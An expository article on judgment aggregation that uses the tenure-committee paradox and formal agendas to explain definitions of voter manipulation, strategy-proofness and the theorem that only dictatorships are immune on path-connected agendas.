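# Judgment aggregation rules that resist manipulation without a dictator

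## Voting on questions that are logically connected

Judgment aggregation is the branch of social choice theory (the mathematical study of how groups decide) that deals with groups answering several yes/no questions at once, when the answer to one question limits the possible answers to others. Courts, hiring committees and expert panels all face such problems. Each member has a consistent set of answers, and the group needs a procedure for combining these sets into one. The field grew out of the discovery that the most obvious procedure, a majority vote on each question, can produce answers that contradict one another.

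### The tenure committee

The standard example is a university committee deciding whether to give a lecturer tenure. Dietrich and List used it in their 2007 article on strategy-proof judgment aggregation and credited it to Bovens and Rabinowicz. The committee must decide whether the lecturer is good at teaching, whether the lecturer is good at research, and whether the lecturer deserves tenure. The university's rules grant tenure if and only if the lecturer is good at both teaching and research. Suppose the three members vote as follows, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

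| | Teaching | Research | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each member's answers are consistent with the university's rule, but the majority's answers, 110, violate it because the committee finds the candidate good at both teaching and research yet refuses tenure.

Two familiar procedures avoid this problem, but here they lead to opposite decisions. Under premise-based voting, the committee takes majority votes only on teaching and research and derives the answer on tenure from the rule. This gives 111, so the candidate gets tenure. Under conclusion-based voting, the committee votes only on tenure. The candidate loses two to one, and the committee takes no view on teaching or research. Premise-based voting appeals to people who think a group should decide on reasons it has collectively endorsed.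 It is also more likely than conclusion-based voting to reach the correct conclusion if each member is more likely than not to judge each premise correctly and the members' errors are suitably independent. Conclusion-based voting lets members agree on what to do without disclosing their reasons.

The problem came from law. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager, who in 1986 described a court deciding a contract case. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives a version in which a judge should rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. Two of three judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach, but only one believes both and would rule for the plaintiff. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit restated it as the "discursive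 dilemma", a problem for any group, whatever the subject of its premises and conclusions. As Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation*, this made the problem both more general and easier to analyse.

Any two majorities of the same committee share at least one member. They can't back two incompatible answers, because the shared member would have to hold both. Three majorities, however, need not have a member in common. In the table, members 1 and 2 form the majority for teaching, members 1 and 3 for research, and members 2 and 3 against tenure. The combination "good teacher, good researcher, no tenure" is a *minimal infeasible combination*, a set of answers that cannot all hold together although any smaller part of it can. Because it involves three issues, the committee can adopt it even though no member accepts it.

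### The formal setting

The economist Robert Wilson proposed the general framework in 1975 to extend Kenneth Arrow's theorem on aggregating rankings to other things a group might want to aggregate. The notation here follows Dokow and Holzman's *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (2010).

There are $m$ issues and $n$ voters. A judgment is a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ of 0s and 1s, one entry for each issue, so there are $2^m$ conceivable judgments. The judgments consistent with the connections between the issues are called *feasible*, and they form a set $X \subseteq \{0,1\}^m$. The issues together with their connections make up the *agenda*. The theory depends on the connections only through $X$.

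A *profile* lists one feasible judgment for each voter, $\mathbf{x} = (x^1, \dots, x^n)$, with superscripts for voters and subscripts for issues. One can picture it as a table like the committee's, with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where every row belongs to $X$. An *aggregator*, or rule, is a function

$$f : X^n \to X$$

that assigns a collective judgment to every profile. Its component $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the group's answer on issue $j$.

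This definition requires the rule to accept every combination of feasible votes and to return a feasible output. On the tenure agenda, issue-wise majority (the majority answer taken on each issue separately) fails the second requirement, since it can return 110. Strictly speaking, it is a function from $X^n$ to the larger set $\{0,1\}^m$. Such functions are still useful as a first step, because their output can be repaired afterwards. Dokow and Holzman also assume that every issue is open, meaning that $X$ contains at least one judgment with a 1 on it and at least one with a 0. This assumption loses no generality, since an issue with only one possible answer needs no vote.

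### Three agendas

For the tenure committee, with the issues in the order teaching, research, tenure,

$$X = \{000,\ 010,\ 100,\ 111\}.$$

Four of the eight conceivable vectors are feasible here, where members cannot dispute the university's rule. Dietrich and List's 2007 version of the example makes the rule a fourth issue that members may vote to reject. Any combination of answers on teaching, research and tenure is then permissible and determines the answer on the fourth issue, so eight of the sixteen vectors are feasible. The members in the table all accept the rule, and the majority's answers are still inconsistent. But the two agendas are mathematically different, and a result about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

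The same paradox can arise with a different feasible set $X$. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) replace the committee with three climate experts. The experts judge whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. The votes are again 111, 100 and 010, and the majority is again 110, which affirms a premise and a conditional while denying what follows from them. If the conditional is read as in ordinary propositional logic, the feasible set is $\{010, 011, 100, 111\}$. The vector 000 is no longer feasible, because a conditional with a false first part counts as true, but 011 now is.

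The ranking of three alternatives $a$, $b$ and $c$ looks like a different sort of problem, but it fits the same mould. Take the three issues "$a$ over $b$", "$b$ over $c$" and "$c$ over $a$". A voter who ranks $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third submits 110. The vector 111 would put $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, which is a circle, and 000 is the same circle run backwards. Every other vector encodes exactly one strict ranking:

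$$X = \{001,\ 010,\ 011,\ 100,\ 101,\ 110\}.$$

In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority voting can turn consistent rankings into a cycle, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (Dokow and Falik, 2018) gives the profile 110, 011, 101, representing the rankings $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$. Two of the three voters prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$, so the majority is 111, which is not a ranking. Some authors phrase the last issue as "$a$ over $c$", which makes 001 and 110 the infeasible vectors but doesn't change the problem. The feasible set becomes sparser with more alternatives. Four alternatives give six pairwise issues and 64 vectors, of which only 24 are rankings.

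In the third agenda a group elects exactly $k$ people out of $m$ candidates. Each candidate is an issue, a 1 elects the candidate, and

$$X = \{x \in \{0,1\}^m : x_1 + \dots + x_m = k\}.$$

Suppose three voters must fill two posts from four candidates, and each ballot marks two candidates 1 for yes and the other two 0 for no. If the ballots are 1100, 1010 and 1001, majority voting on each candidate elects only the first and leaves a post empty. If they are 1100, 1010 and 0110, it elects three people. Any three yeses are a minimal infeasible combination here, and so are any three noes.

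Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, treat the more general case of committees with at least $k$ and at most $k'$ members. With three candidates, $k = 1$ and $k' = 2$, the feasible set consists of every vector except 000 and 111. This is also the feasible set for ranking three alternatives, so any theorem about one problem applies to the other. Both belong to the family that Filmus (2025) studies in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, where the number of 1s in a vector determines whether it is feasible.

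### Conditions on rules

Six notions come up constantly. The examples all use the tenure agenda with an odd number of voters.

*Consistency* requires that the collective judgment always be feasible. Premise-based voting is consistent because it derives the answer on tenure from the answers on teaching and research.

*Completeness* requires the collective judgment to answer every issue. Conclusion-based voting is incomplete: it leaves teaching and research undecided.

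*Independence* requires the collective answer on an issue to depend only on the votes on that issue. Formally, if $x^i_j = y^i_j$ for every voter $i$, then $f_j(\mathbf{x}) = f_j(\mathbf{y})$. Premise-based voting violates this. The profiles (111, 100, 010) and (111, 000, 000) contain the same votes on tenure, one for and two against, but the candidate gets tenure only in the first.

*Monotonicity* means that a voter who switches to an answer never causes the group to switch away from it. Majority voting on an issue has this property, but a parity rule, under which the group answers yes when an odd number of voters say yes, does not. If one member of three says yes, the group says yes, but if a second member then switches to yes, the group switches to no.

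*Anonymity* requires that swapping the voters' names leave the outcome unchanged. A rule is anonymous if a clerk can apply it to unsigned ballots. A rule that gives the chair of a five-member committee three votes on every issue and everyone else one is not anonymous, although the chair still needs the support of one colleague for a majority.

A rule is a *dictatorship* if there is one fixed voter $d$ with $f(\mathbf{x}) = x^d$ for every profile $\mathbf{x}$. A voter whose judgment matches the outcome in one profile need not be a dictator. In the tenure table, for example, premise-based voting returns exactly what member 1 submitted, but it would have returned 000 if the other two had both voted 000.

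| Rule on the tenure agenda | Consistent | Complete | Independent | Monotone | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-wise majority | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Premise-based voting | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based voting | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity on each issue | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dictatorship of member 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

None of these five rules meets every condition, and whether any other rule does depends on the agenda. Independence is the condition people most often question. Dietrich and List (2026) ask why the group's answer on one issue should ignore votes on other issues that plainly bear on it. In the tenure case, for example, members base their views on tenure entirely on their views of the teaching and research. The main argument for independence is its close tie to honest voting.

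### Truthful votes

A rule can produce the collective judgment its designers intended only if voters submit the judgments they actually hold, and usually nobody else can check what those are. But a voter can gain by submitting a false judgment. Under premise-based voting, member 3, who opposes tenure, can block it by submitting 000 instead of 010, because research then loses its majority.

Member 3 gains on tenure and loses on research, so whether this is a successful manipulation depends on what member 3 cares about. Different assumptions about this lead to stricter or weaker definitions of immunity to manipulation. Under the strictest definition, on many agendas, dictatorships are the only immune rules that are consistent, complete and at all responsive to the votes. (Responsiveness is required because a rule that always returns 000 also gives nobody a reason to lie.) Weaker definitions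 allow more rules, though how many more is still being worked out. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) addresses a case that had remained open, the ranking of four or more alternatives. The remaining question is which rules other than dictatorship give voters no reason to lie, and what those rules give up.

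## What counts as manipulation

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known theorem on strategic voting. It covers elections in which each voter ranks the candidates and the rule picks one winner. If at least three candidates can win, every rule except a dictatorship sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie. A reason to lie is easy to define here. A voter has one if submitting a false ranking would change the winner from $a$ to $b$ and she truly ranks $b$ above $a$.

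This definition works because the ballot contains the voter's preferences over every possible outcome. A judgment contains much less information. Member 3 of the tenure committee submits 010, which doesn't show whether she would rather see the committee adopt 111, which agrees with her on research, or 100, which agrees with her on tenure. Slavkovik says that incentives are built into voting problems but not into judgment aggregation.

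Although a ranking is itself a preference, a voter's ranking of the alternatives also doesn't determine which group rankings she prefers. Lederer considers a voter with true ranking $abc$ who must compare the group rankings $bac$ and $cab$. The ranking $bac$ preserves two of her three pairwise comparisons, $a$ over $c$ and $b$ over $c$. The ranking $cab$ preserves only $a$ over $b$, but she may prefer it if she cares most about that comparison.

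De Haan (2016), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, objects to asking every voter to rank all the feasible judgments, because $m$ issues can produce up to $2^m$ of them. With 20 issues, a voter might have to rank more than a million outcomes, whereas attaching a weight to each issue takes only 20 numbers. Most authors therefore collect judgments alone and add an assumption about what voters want. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025), which studies how a group can combine its members' views on which actions are acceptable, explicitly takes this approach. It treats the judgments as given statements of belief and restricts preferences only when it turns to misreporting.

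The usual assumption is that a voter wants the group's answers to match her own. This leaves open how she compares an outcome that matches her answers on some issues with one that matches them on others, and definitions of manipulation differ on this point.

### Four definitions

Take a voter $i$ with true judgment $x^i$ and hold everyone else's votes, $x^{-i}$, constant. Let $z = f(x^i, x^{-i})$ be the outcome if she votes honestly and $w = f(y, x^{-i})$ the outcome if she submits a false judgment $y$. The lie *gains* issue $j$ if $w_j = x^i_j \neq z_j$, so that the group moves to her true answer. It *loses* issue $j$ if $z_j = x^i_j \neq w_j$. Because each issue has only two answers, every issue on which $z$ and $w$ differ is either a gain or a loss. Write $G$ for the set of gains and $L$ for the set of losses. The definitions of Dokow and Falik then come to this:

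- The lie is a *partial manipulation* if $G$ is not empty.
- It is a *Hamming manipulation* if $d(x^i, w) < d(x^i, z)$, where $d$ is the Hamming distance, the number of issues on which two judgments differ. This holds exactly when $|G| > |L|$.
- It is a *weighted Hamming manipulation* if the same inequality holds for the distance $d_\omega(x, y) = \sum_j \omega_j |x_j - y_j|$, where the weights $\omega_j$ add up to one. This holds exactly when the issues in $G$ weigh more in total than the issues in $L$.
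- It is a *full manipulation* if $G$ is not empty and $L$ is.

Dokow and Falik give all voters the same weights, while de Haan lets each voter choose her own. A rule is immune to a kind of manipulation if no voter can carry it out by lying at any profile.

A full manipulation gains at least one issue and loses none, so it is a weighted Hamming manipulation whenever all the weights are positive. Any weighted Hamming manipulation must gain at least one issue, so it is also a partial manipulation. Immunity to partial manipulation is therefore the strictest test, because a rule that passes it is immune to everything on the list. A rule immune to Hamming manipulation is also immune to full manipulation, so immunity to full manipulation is the weakest test.

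A lie is a partial manipulation if it benefits the voter under *some* positive weights on the issues, and a full manipulation if it benefits her under *every* choice of positive weights. A lie that gains her even one issue is a partial manipulation, because she might put nearly all the weight on that issue. For the same reason, a lie that loses her even one issue is not a full manipulation. A designer who knows nothing about what the voters care about, and wants nobody to benefit from lying, has to rule out partial manipulation. A designer who rules out only full manipulation prevents just the lies that would benefit a voter whatever her weights.

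When member 3 falsely votes 000 under premise-based voting, the outcome changes from 111 to 100. This is a partial manipulation. It is not a Hamming manipulation, because both outcomes differ from member 3's true judgment, 010, on two issues. It is a weighted Hamming manipulation exactly when tenure has more weight than research.

If we count issues, whether a lie is a manipulation also depends on how the committee writes its agenda. Suppose the committee adds a fourth issue, whether to give the lecturer a permanent office, and university rules give an office to everyone with tenure and to nobody else. Member 3's true judgment is now 0100. Her honest vote leads to 1111, at distance 3, and her lie leads to 1000, at distance 2. The lie is now a Hamming manipulation, although the committee has nothing new to decide. Duplicating an issue in this way never changes whether a lie is a partial or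 full manipulation.

A designer can also keep the definition of a gain and weaken the test by applying it only at certain profiles, such as those where the issue-wise majority is consistent.

### Three lies under plurality rule

Dokow and Falik illustrate the definitions with the ranking of three alternatives, where the issues are "$a$ over $b$", "$b$ over $c$" and "$c$ over $a$". The rule is plurality, under which the group adopts the ranking that the most voters submit. Ties go to the ranking that comes first in a fixed order, which puts 110 ahead of 101, and 101 ahead of 011, 010 and 001. In each profile below, the three ballots all differ, so the fixed order picks the honest outcome. Voter 2's true judgment is always 011, the ranking $bca$.

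| Honest ballots | Honest outcome | Voter 2 reports | New outcome | Gains | Losses | Kind of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 011, 101 | 110 | 101 | 101 | $c$ over $a$ | $b$ over $c$ | partial only |
| 101, 011, 010 | 101 | 010 | 010 | $b$ over $a$, $b$ over $c$ | $c$ over $a$ | Hamming, not full |
| 101, 011, 001 | 101 | 001 | 001 | $b$ over $a$ | none | full |

When voter 2 reports 101, she gains one issue and loses another. The lie succeeds if the contest between $c$ and $a$ is the one she cares about, but leaves her no better or worse off if she only counts issues. Reporting 010 gains her two issues and loses her one. Most people would call that a success, but a voter who cares more about $c$ beating $a$ than about the other two contests together would regret it.

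Reporting 001 has no such drawback. Voter 2 believes $bca$, and the honest outcome, $cab$, agrees with her only in putting $c$ above $a$. If she reports $cba$, as voter 3 does, that ranking gets two votes out of three. The group then puts $b$ above $a$, as she wants, and still puts $c$ above $a$. It also puts $c$ above $b$, against her wishes, but so does the honest outcome.

Plurality is open to even the most blatant manipulation, as the lie 001 shows, although its outcome is always feasible because it is a judgment that some voter submitted. A voter whose judgment nobody else shares may do better by submitting a similar one with more support, as supporters of small parties do in ordinary elections.

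### Opportunities and incentives

Dietrich and List (2007) distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to do so. They call a rule manipulable by a voter on an issue, at a given profile, if the honest outcome disagrees with her on that issue and some false vote would bring the group to her answer. This is a partial manipulation. The definition doesn't mention preferences, so they call it an *opportunity* to manipulate. Whether she has an *incentive* also depends on what she wants. Under premise-based voting, members 2 and 3 of the tenure committee both have an opportunity to block tenure, but neither necessarily has an incentive.

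They also define opportunities for manipulation on any chosen subset of the issues, which is useful when voters care only about the premises or only about the conclusion.

In 2026 Dietrich and List extended the idea to issues with many possible values, such as an economic forecast. Here a voter has an opportunity to manipulate if a false report would move the group's value in the direction of her own. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 30 and the group takes the average, 20. The expert who believes 30 can bring the average to exactly 30 by reporting 60. If the group takes the median instead, raising her report changes nothing and lowering it cannot help her. The definition counts any movement in the right direction, even one that overshoots the voter's own estimate. Overshooting is impossible on yes/no issues, where moving towards an answer means reaching it. Dietrich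 and List add that whether people use an opportunity depends on how much they know about the other votes and on whether they care about their own truthfulness as well as the outcome.

To model incentives, the 2007 article gives each voter a preference relation over the group's possible judgments. It must be transitive, but it may leave some pairs of judgments uncompared. The crucial modelling choice is which preference relations are compatible with a given true judgment, and Dietrich and List consider three main families:

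- *Unrestricted preferences*: any preference relation is possible, whatever the voter believes.
- *Top-respecting preferences*: the voter likes no outcome better than her own judgment.
- *Closeness-respecting preferences*: if one outcome agrees with the voter on every issue where another outcome does, and possibly on more, she likes it at least as much.

Each family contains the next. Member 3's case makes the difference concrete. Her true judgment is 010, and the feasible outcomes are 000, 010, 100 and 111. If she is never indifferent between two outcomes, there are 24 ways for her to order them. Six of these put 010 first and so respect the top. Closeness adds one more requirement, that 000 come above 100, because 100 agrees with her only on tenure and 000 agrees with her on both tenure and teaching. It doesn't restrict the position of 111, which agrees with her on research alone. That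 leaves three orders:

$$010 \succ 111 \succ 000 \succ 100, \qquad 010 \succ 000 \succ 111 \succ 100, \qquad 010 \succ 000 \succ 100 \succ 111.$$

Her lie under premise-based voting changes the outcome from 111 to 100. Only a voter with the order $010 \succ 000 \succ 100 \succ 111$ would want that change. She therefore has an opportunity to manipulate in all three cases but an incentive to do so in only one.

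A rule is *strategy-proof* for a family of preferences if no voter with a preference in the family ever does better by lying than by voting honestly. The larger the family, the harder this is to achieve. Dietrich and List prove that, on any agenda, a rule is strategy-proof for all closeness-respecting preferences if and only if it is immune to partial manipulation.

Suppose first that some voter has a partial manipulation that gains issue $j$. Let her prefer every outcome that agrees with her on $j$ to every outcome that does not, and be otherwise indifferent. This preference respects closeness, and the lie makes her better off, so the rule is not strategy-proof for the family.

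Now suppose that nobody has a partial manipulation. If a voter's lie changes the outcome from $z$ to $w$, then $z$ already agreed with her true judgment on every issue where $w$ does. So $z$ is at least as close to her judgment as $w$, and any closeness-respecting preference ranks $z$ at least as high, which means that lying never helps her.

A critic can object that the first half of the proof depends on a voter with an extreme preference. Immunity to partial manipulation guards against people who would sacrifice every other issue for one. Authors who find this excessive usually narrow the family of preferences to a single one. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), for example, assumes that a voter likes her own judgment best and ranks all others by their Hamming distance from it, though it notes that other distances would also work. Member 3 would then rank 010 first, 000 second,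 and 100 and 111 tied for last, so she has no reason to lie in the tenure example.

Lederer makes a similar choice for rankings. The *Kemeny distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently, which is the Hamming distance between the vectors that encode them. Lederer's condition, Kemeny-strategyproofness, is thus immunity to Hamming manipulation on the ranking agenda. It is much weaker than strategy-proofness for all closeness-respecting preferences, so theorems showing that only dictatorships satisfy the stronger condition do not settle which rules satisfy Kemeny-strategyproofness.

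Closeness-respecting preferences generalise *single-peaked* preferences. If political positions lie on a line from left to right, a voter's preferences are single-peaked when she has a favourite position and likes positions less the farther they are from it on either side. Nehring and Puppe showed in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* that the same idea works without a line. They count an alternative $y$ as between $x$ and $z$ if it has every relevant property that $x$ and $z$ share. A voter's preferences are then single-peaked if she prefers $y$ to $z$ whenever $y$ lies between $z$ and her favourite. If the relevant properties are the answers to the issues, single-peaked preferences are closeness-respecting preferences, with the voter's judgment as her favourite.

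Nehring and Puppe let voters submit whole preference orderings. They prove that if the rule must be strategy-proof for a sufficiently rich set of single-peaked preferences, and every alternative can win, the outcome can depend only on each voter's favourite. This answers the worry that judgment aggregation loses useful information by collecting so little from each voter, because a rule that passes the strict test could not use the rest, although one that passes only a weaker test might.

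### Lies that land in between

The weakest test also appears in economists' work on rankings. Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, call a rule strategy-proof if a voter's misreporting never produces a different group ranking that lies between the honest outcome and the voter's own ranking. A ranking lies between two others if it agrees with both wherever they agree with each other. Later authors call this condition *betweenness strategy-proofness*.

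This is the same condition as immunity to full manipulation, because a lie is a full manipulation exactly when it changes the outcome to one between the voter's judgment and the honest outcome. Dokow and Falik write $[a, b]$ for the set of vectors that agree with $a$ and $b$ on every issue where $a$ and $b$ agree. Suppose the new outcome $w$ differs from the honest outcome $z$ and belongs to $[x^i, z]$, where $x^i$ is the voter's judgment. Then $w$ agrees with the voter wherever $z$ did, so she loses no issue. Where $w$ differs from $z$, she must have disagreed with $z$, and because each issue has only two answers, $w$ agrees with her and she gains that issue. Conversely, if a lie gains her an issue and loses her none, then $w$ differs from $z$ and agrees with both $x^i$ and $z$ wherever they agree, so it belongs to $[x^i, z]$.

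In the plurality example, voter 2's own ranking is $bca$, and her lie moves the group's ranking from $cab$ to $cba$. Starting from $bca$, swapping the neighbours $b$ and $c$ gives $cba$, and then swapping $a$ and $b$ gives $cab$. The distances therefore satisfy $d(011, 001) + d(001, 101) = 1 + 1 = d(011, 101)$.

Bossert and Sprumont regard their condition as "the weakest meaningful definition" for rules that output a ranking. Some well-known rules still fail it, including the Borda rule, which awards points for each alternative's position on the ballots, and the Copeland rule, which orders alternatives by their record in pairwise majority contests.

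Athanasoglou (2016), in *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria*, argues that this condition can be too weak, using an example with seven voters and six alternatives. The group uses the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. Voter 1's true ranking is $bfdeca$. If she reports it, the group's ranking is $cfbdae$, which puts her second-to-last alternative first and disagrees with her true ranking on six pairs. If she reports $afbedc$ instead, the group's ranking is $fbdaec$, which disagrees with her true ranking on only three pairs.

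Her lie makes the outcome agree with her ranking on four more pairs, since $b$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ all now rank above $c$. It also makes the outcome disagree with her on one pair, $c$ and $a$, the two alternatives she likes least. Because of that pair, the new outcome is not between her ranking and the honest outcome, so betweenness strategy-proofness does not count the lie as manipulation, even though she would very likely tell it.

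Athanasoglou concludes that a test should compare distances, which leads to the condition that Lederer later studied. Lederer defends the Kemeny distance partly by arguing that people who aggregate rankings in practice often minimise total Kemeny distance already, and so implicitly assume that voters want the result to be near their own ranking. This is a reasonable but crude default, because the Kemeny distance treats swapping a voter's top two alternatives the same as swapping her bottom two. A member of a hiring committee with one post to fill would care more about the top two. Weighted distances can correct this if the designer knows the weights.

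### Does a voter want the group to agree with her?

All of these definitions measure gains by agreement with the voter's true judgment. Dietrich and List test that assumption with an oil-company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. The government will raise taxes on emissions if and only if the group accepts this proposition, so she does not want the group to accept it. Her preferences are not even top-respecting, since the outcome that matches her own judgment is the one she wants to avoid.

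If the owner sits on a panel of three that votes on this single question by majority, nobody can manipulate the vote in any of the four senses, because voting against one's true answer never brings the group to it. But if the other two members split, she can save money by voting no, and she will. She would also report the opposite of what she believes if she were dictator, even though a dictatorship is immune to partial manipulation. The owner has an incentive but no opportunity to manipulate, whereas the reverse might be true of member 3 of the tenure committee.

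Dietrich and List treat the link between believing something and wanting the group to endorse it as an empirical matter that varies from group to group. They think the link is plausible for members who want the group to reach the truth and who take their own judgments to be true. The second condition matters because a member who thinks her colleagues are more likely to be right than she is may care more that the group gets the answer right than that it agrees with her.

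The link can also hold for people who don't care about truth as such. Suppose the members all want the same results from the group's action but hold different beliefs about how to get them. Each is convinced that acting on her own beliefs would work, so each wants the group to adopt them. If the ballots express desires instead of beliefs, the assumption that the link holds needs much less defence, so it is more natural for rankings of job candidates or policies than for verdicts on matters of fact.

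A voter who wants the group to adopt her exact judgment may not always want the outcome to be as close to it as possible. Suppose a group must fill two posts from four candidates, and a voter's true judgment is 1100 because she thinks candidates 1 and 2 work superbly together. The outcome 1010 agrees with her about candidates 1 and 4, while 0011 agrees with her about none of them, so closeness-respecting preferences never rank 0011 above 1010. But she may prefer 0011 because she thinks candidate 1 is useless without candidate 2, while candidates 3 and 4 make a decent team. A lie that moved the group from 0011 to 1010 would be a full manipulation by definition, even though she would not want that change.

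## The strictest test and the agendas on which a non-dictator can pass it

Majority voting on a single issue is immune to partial manipulation, the strictest of the four tests. When several issues are connected, the connections determine whether any rule other than a dictatorship is immune.

### Immunity is independence plus monotonicity

Any rule that accepts every combination of feasible judgments is immune to partial manipulation if and only if it is independent and monotone. Nehring and Puppe showed this, as did Dietrich and List.

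Suppose a rule is independent and monotone, and the group disagrees with voter $i$ on issue $j$ after an honest vote. If she lies only about other issues, the votes on $j$ stay the same, so by independence the group's answer on $j$ does too. If she lies about $j$, she votes for the answer the group already gives, so by monotonicity the group keeps that answer. She therefore can't bring the group to agree with her on $j$ by lying.

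Conversely, an immune rule must be monotone. If it were not, a voter could switch to the group's answer on $j$ and cause the group to switch to the answer she had just left. If that was her true answer, her lie would make the group agree with her on $j$.

If the rule were not independent, two profiles would contain the same votes on $j$ but lead to different group answers on $j$. Replacing the voters' judgments one at a time turns one profile into the other. At some step the group's answer on $j$ flips, although the voter whose judgment changed gives the same answer on $j$ before and after. One of her two judgments makes the group's answer match hers, and the other does not. If she truly holds the one that does not, she can get her answer on $j$ by submitting the other. Member 3 does this under premise-based voting when she replaces 010 with 000, which changes the group's decision on tenure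 but not her own vote on it.

Dokow and Falik note that the proof also works for rules whose output may be infeasible. Issue-wise majority therefore passes the strictest test on every agenda, although its judgments may be inconsistent. Conclusion-based voting also passes, but it leaves the premises undecided.

The argument treats each issue separately, so a rule that is independent and monotone on some issues is immune to manipulation on those issues. Premise-based voting decides teaching and research by majority vote, so no member can bring the committee's judgment on either one into line with their own by lying. Dietrich and List conclude that it is strategy-proof for "reason-oriented" members, who care only about the premises. If members care only about tenure, those who oppose it do best to vote no on both premises, and those who favour it already vote yes on both. The committee then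 grants tenure exactly when a majority favours it, as it would under conclusion-based voting.

### Winning coalitions

Call a set of voters *winning* for an answer if the group adopts that answer when everyone in the set votes for it and everyone else votes against it. An independent and monotone rule is fully described by its winning sets for each answer on each issue. By monotonicity, a winning set stays winning when more voters join. Because the group must answer every issue, a set is winning for yes exactly when the remaining voters are not winning for no.

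Nehring and Puppe showed that such a rule is consistent if and only if, for every minimal infeasible combination of answers, the winning sets chosen for its answers, one for each, always have a member in common. If they do, the group can't adopt the combination, because the common member would have to hold all of it herself. If some choice of sets has no common member, each voter is missing from at least one of them. She can reject that set's answer and accept all the others, which is feasible because the combination is minimal. If every voter does this, the group adopts the whole infeasible combination.

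For anonymous rules only the sizes of the sets matter, so each answer $a$ has a quota $q_a$, the number of votes it needs. The quotas for yes and no on an issue add up to $n+1$, and consistency requires

$$\sum_{a \in C} (n - q_a) < n$$

for every minimal infeasible combination $C$. The term $n - q_a$ is the largest number of voters who can oppose $a$ without defeating it. If these numbers add up to $n$ or more, the voters can share out the rejections so that nobody accepts the whole combination but the group does.

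### How entailments concentrate power

An answer $a$ on one issue *conditionally entails* an answer $b$ on another if some minimal infeasible combination contains $a$ and the opposite of $b$. Anyone who accepts everything in that combination except the opposite of $b$ must then accept $b$. On the tenure agenda, "good teacher, good researcher, no tenure" is a minimal infeasible combination. "Good teacher" conditionally entails "tenure", given "good researcher", and also "not a good researcher", given "no tenure".

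An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every answer to every other, including from yes to no on the same issue. Nehring and Puppe call the property *total blockedness*. The two definitions differ slightly but are equivalent for agendas with finitely many issues.

The dictatorship theorem says that, on a path-connected agenda with at least two voters, a rule is a dictatorship if and only if it meets these conditions:

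- it accepts every profile of feasible judgments;
- it always returns a feasible judgment that answers every issue;
- it is *responsive*, meaning that on each issue some profiles lead to yes and others to no;
- it is immune to partial manipulation.

The hard part of the theorem is showing that any rule meeting the four conditions is a dictatorship. Such a rule is independent and monotone, and it must follow every unanimous vote. If the group says yes on an issue in some profile, and the remaining voters switch to yes one by one, the group's answer stays yes. The group therefore says yes when everyone does, and the same argument works for no.

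Next, if $a$ conditionally entails $b$, then any set $S$ that is winning for $a$ is also winning for $b$. Suppose the members of $S$ accept both $a$ and $b$, everyone else rejects both, and all voters accept the rest of the minimal infeasible combination that links $a$ and $b$. Each voter's answers differ from that combination in exactly one place, so they are feasible. The group accepts $a$ because $S$ is winning for it, and it accepts the rest unanimously. It must therefore accept $b$ as well, or it would adopt the infeasible combination. On a path-connected agenda, a chain of conditional entailments leads from any answer to any other, so every answer on every issue has the same winning sets.

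A path-connected agenda must also have a minimal infeasible combination of at least three answers. If every minimal infeasible combination had only two, every entailment would hold without conditions, and a chain of entailments from yes to no on the same issue would mean that nobody could ever answer yes to it.

Take such a combination, with answers $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and perhaps others. If $S$ and $T$ are winning sets, their overlap must be winning too. Suppose it were not, and let the voters in both sets reject only $a_1$, those in $T$ but not $S$ reject only $a_2$, and those outside $T$ reject only $a_3$. Then $a_1$ passes because only the overlap opposes it, $a_2$ because all of $S$ supports it, and $a_3$ because all of $T$ supports it. Everyone accepts any other answers in the combination, so the group adopts the whole infeasible combination.

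With three voters and majority voting, this construction is Condorcet's paradox. If $S = \{1,2\}$, $T = \{2,3\}$ and the circular ranking is 111, the voters submit 110, 011 and 101.

Because overlaps of winning sets are winning, the set of voters who belong to every winning set is itself winning. It can't be empty, since the group never adopts an answer that everyone rejects. Let $d$ be one of its members. The set of all voters except $d$ is not winning, so the set containing only $d$ is winning, and the group always adopts $d$'s judgment.

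The theorem fails without responsiveness. Suppose the tenure committee also votes on the university's rule, which makes the agenda path-connected. The committee could always find the lecturer a poor teacher, refuse tenure and accept the rule, and decide only the research question by majority vote. This procedure is consistent, anonymous and immune, but it is not responsive, because three of the four outcomes are fixed in advance. Dietrich and List show that on agendas with especially rich connections, any immune, consistent and complete rule is either constant or a dictatorship, even if responsiveness is not required.

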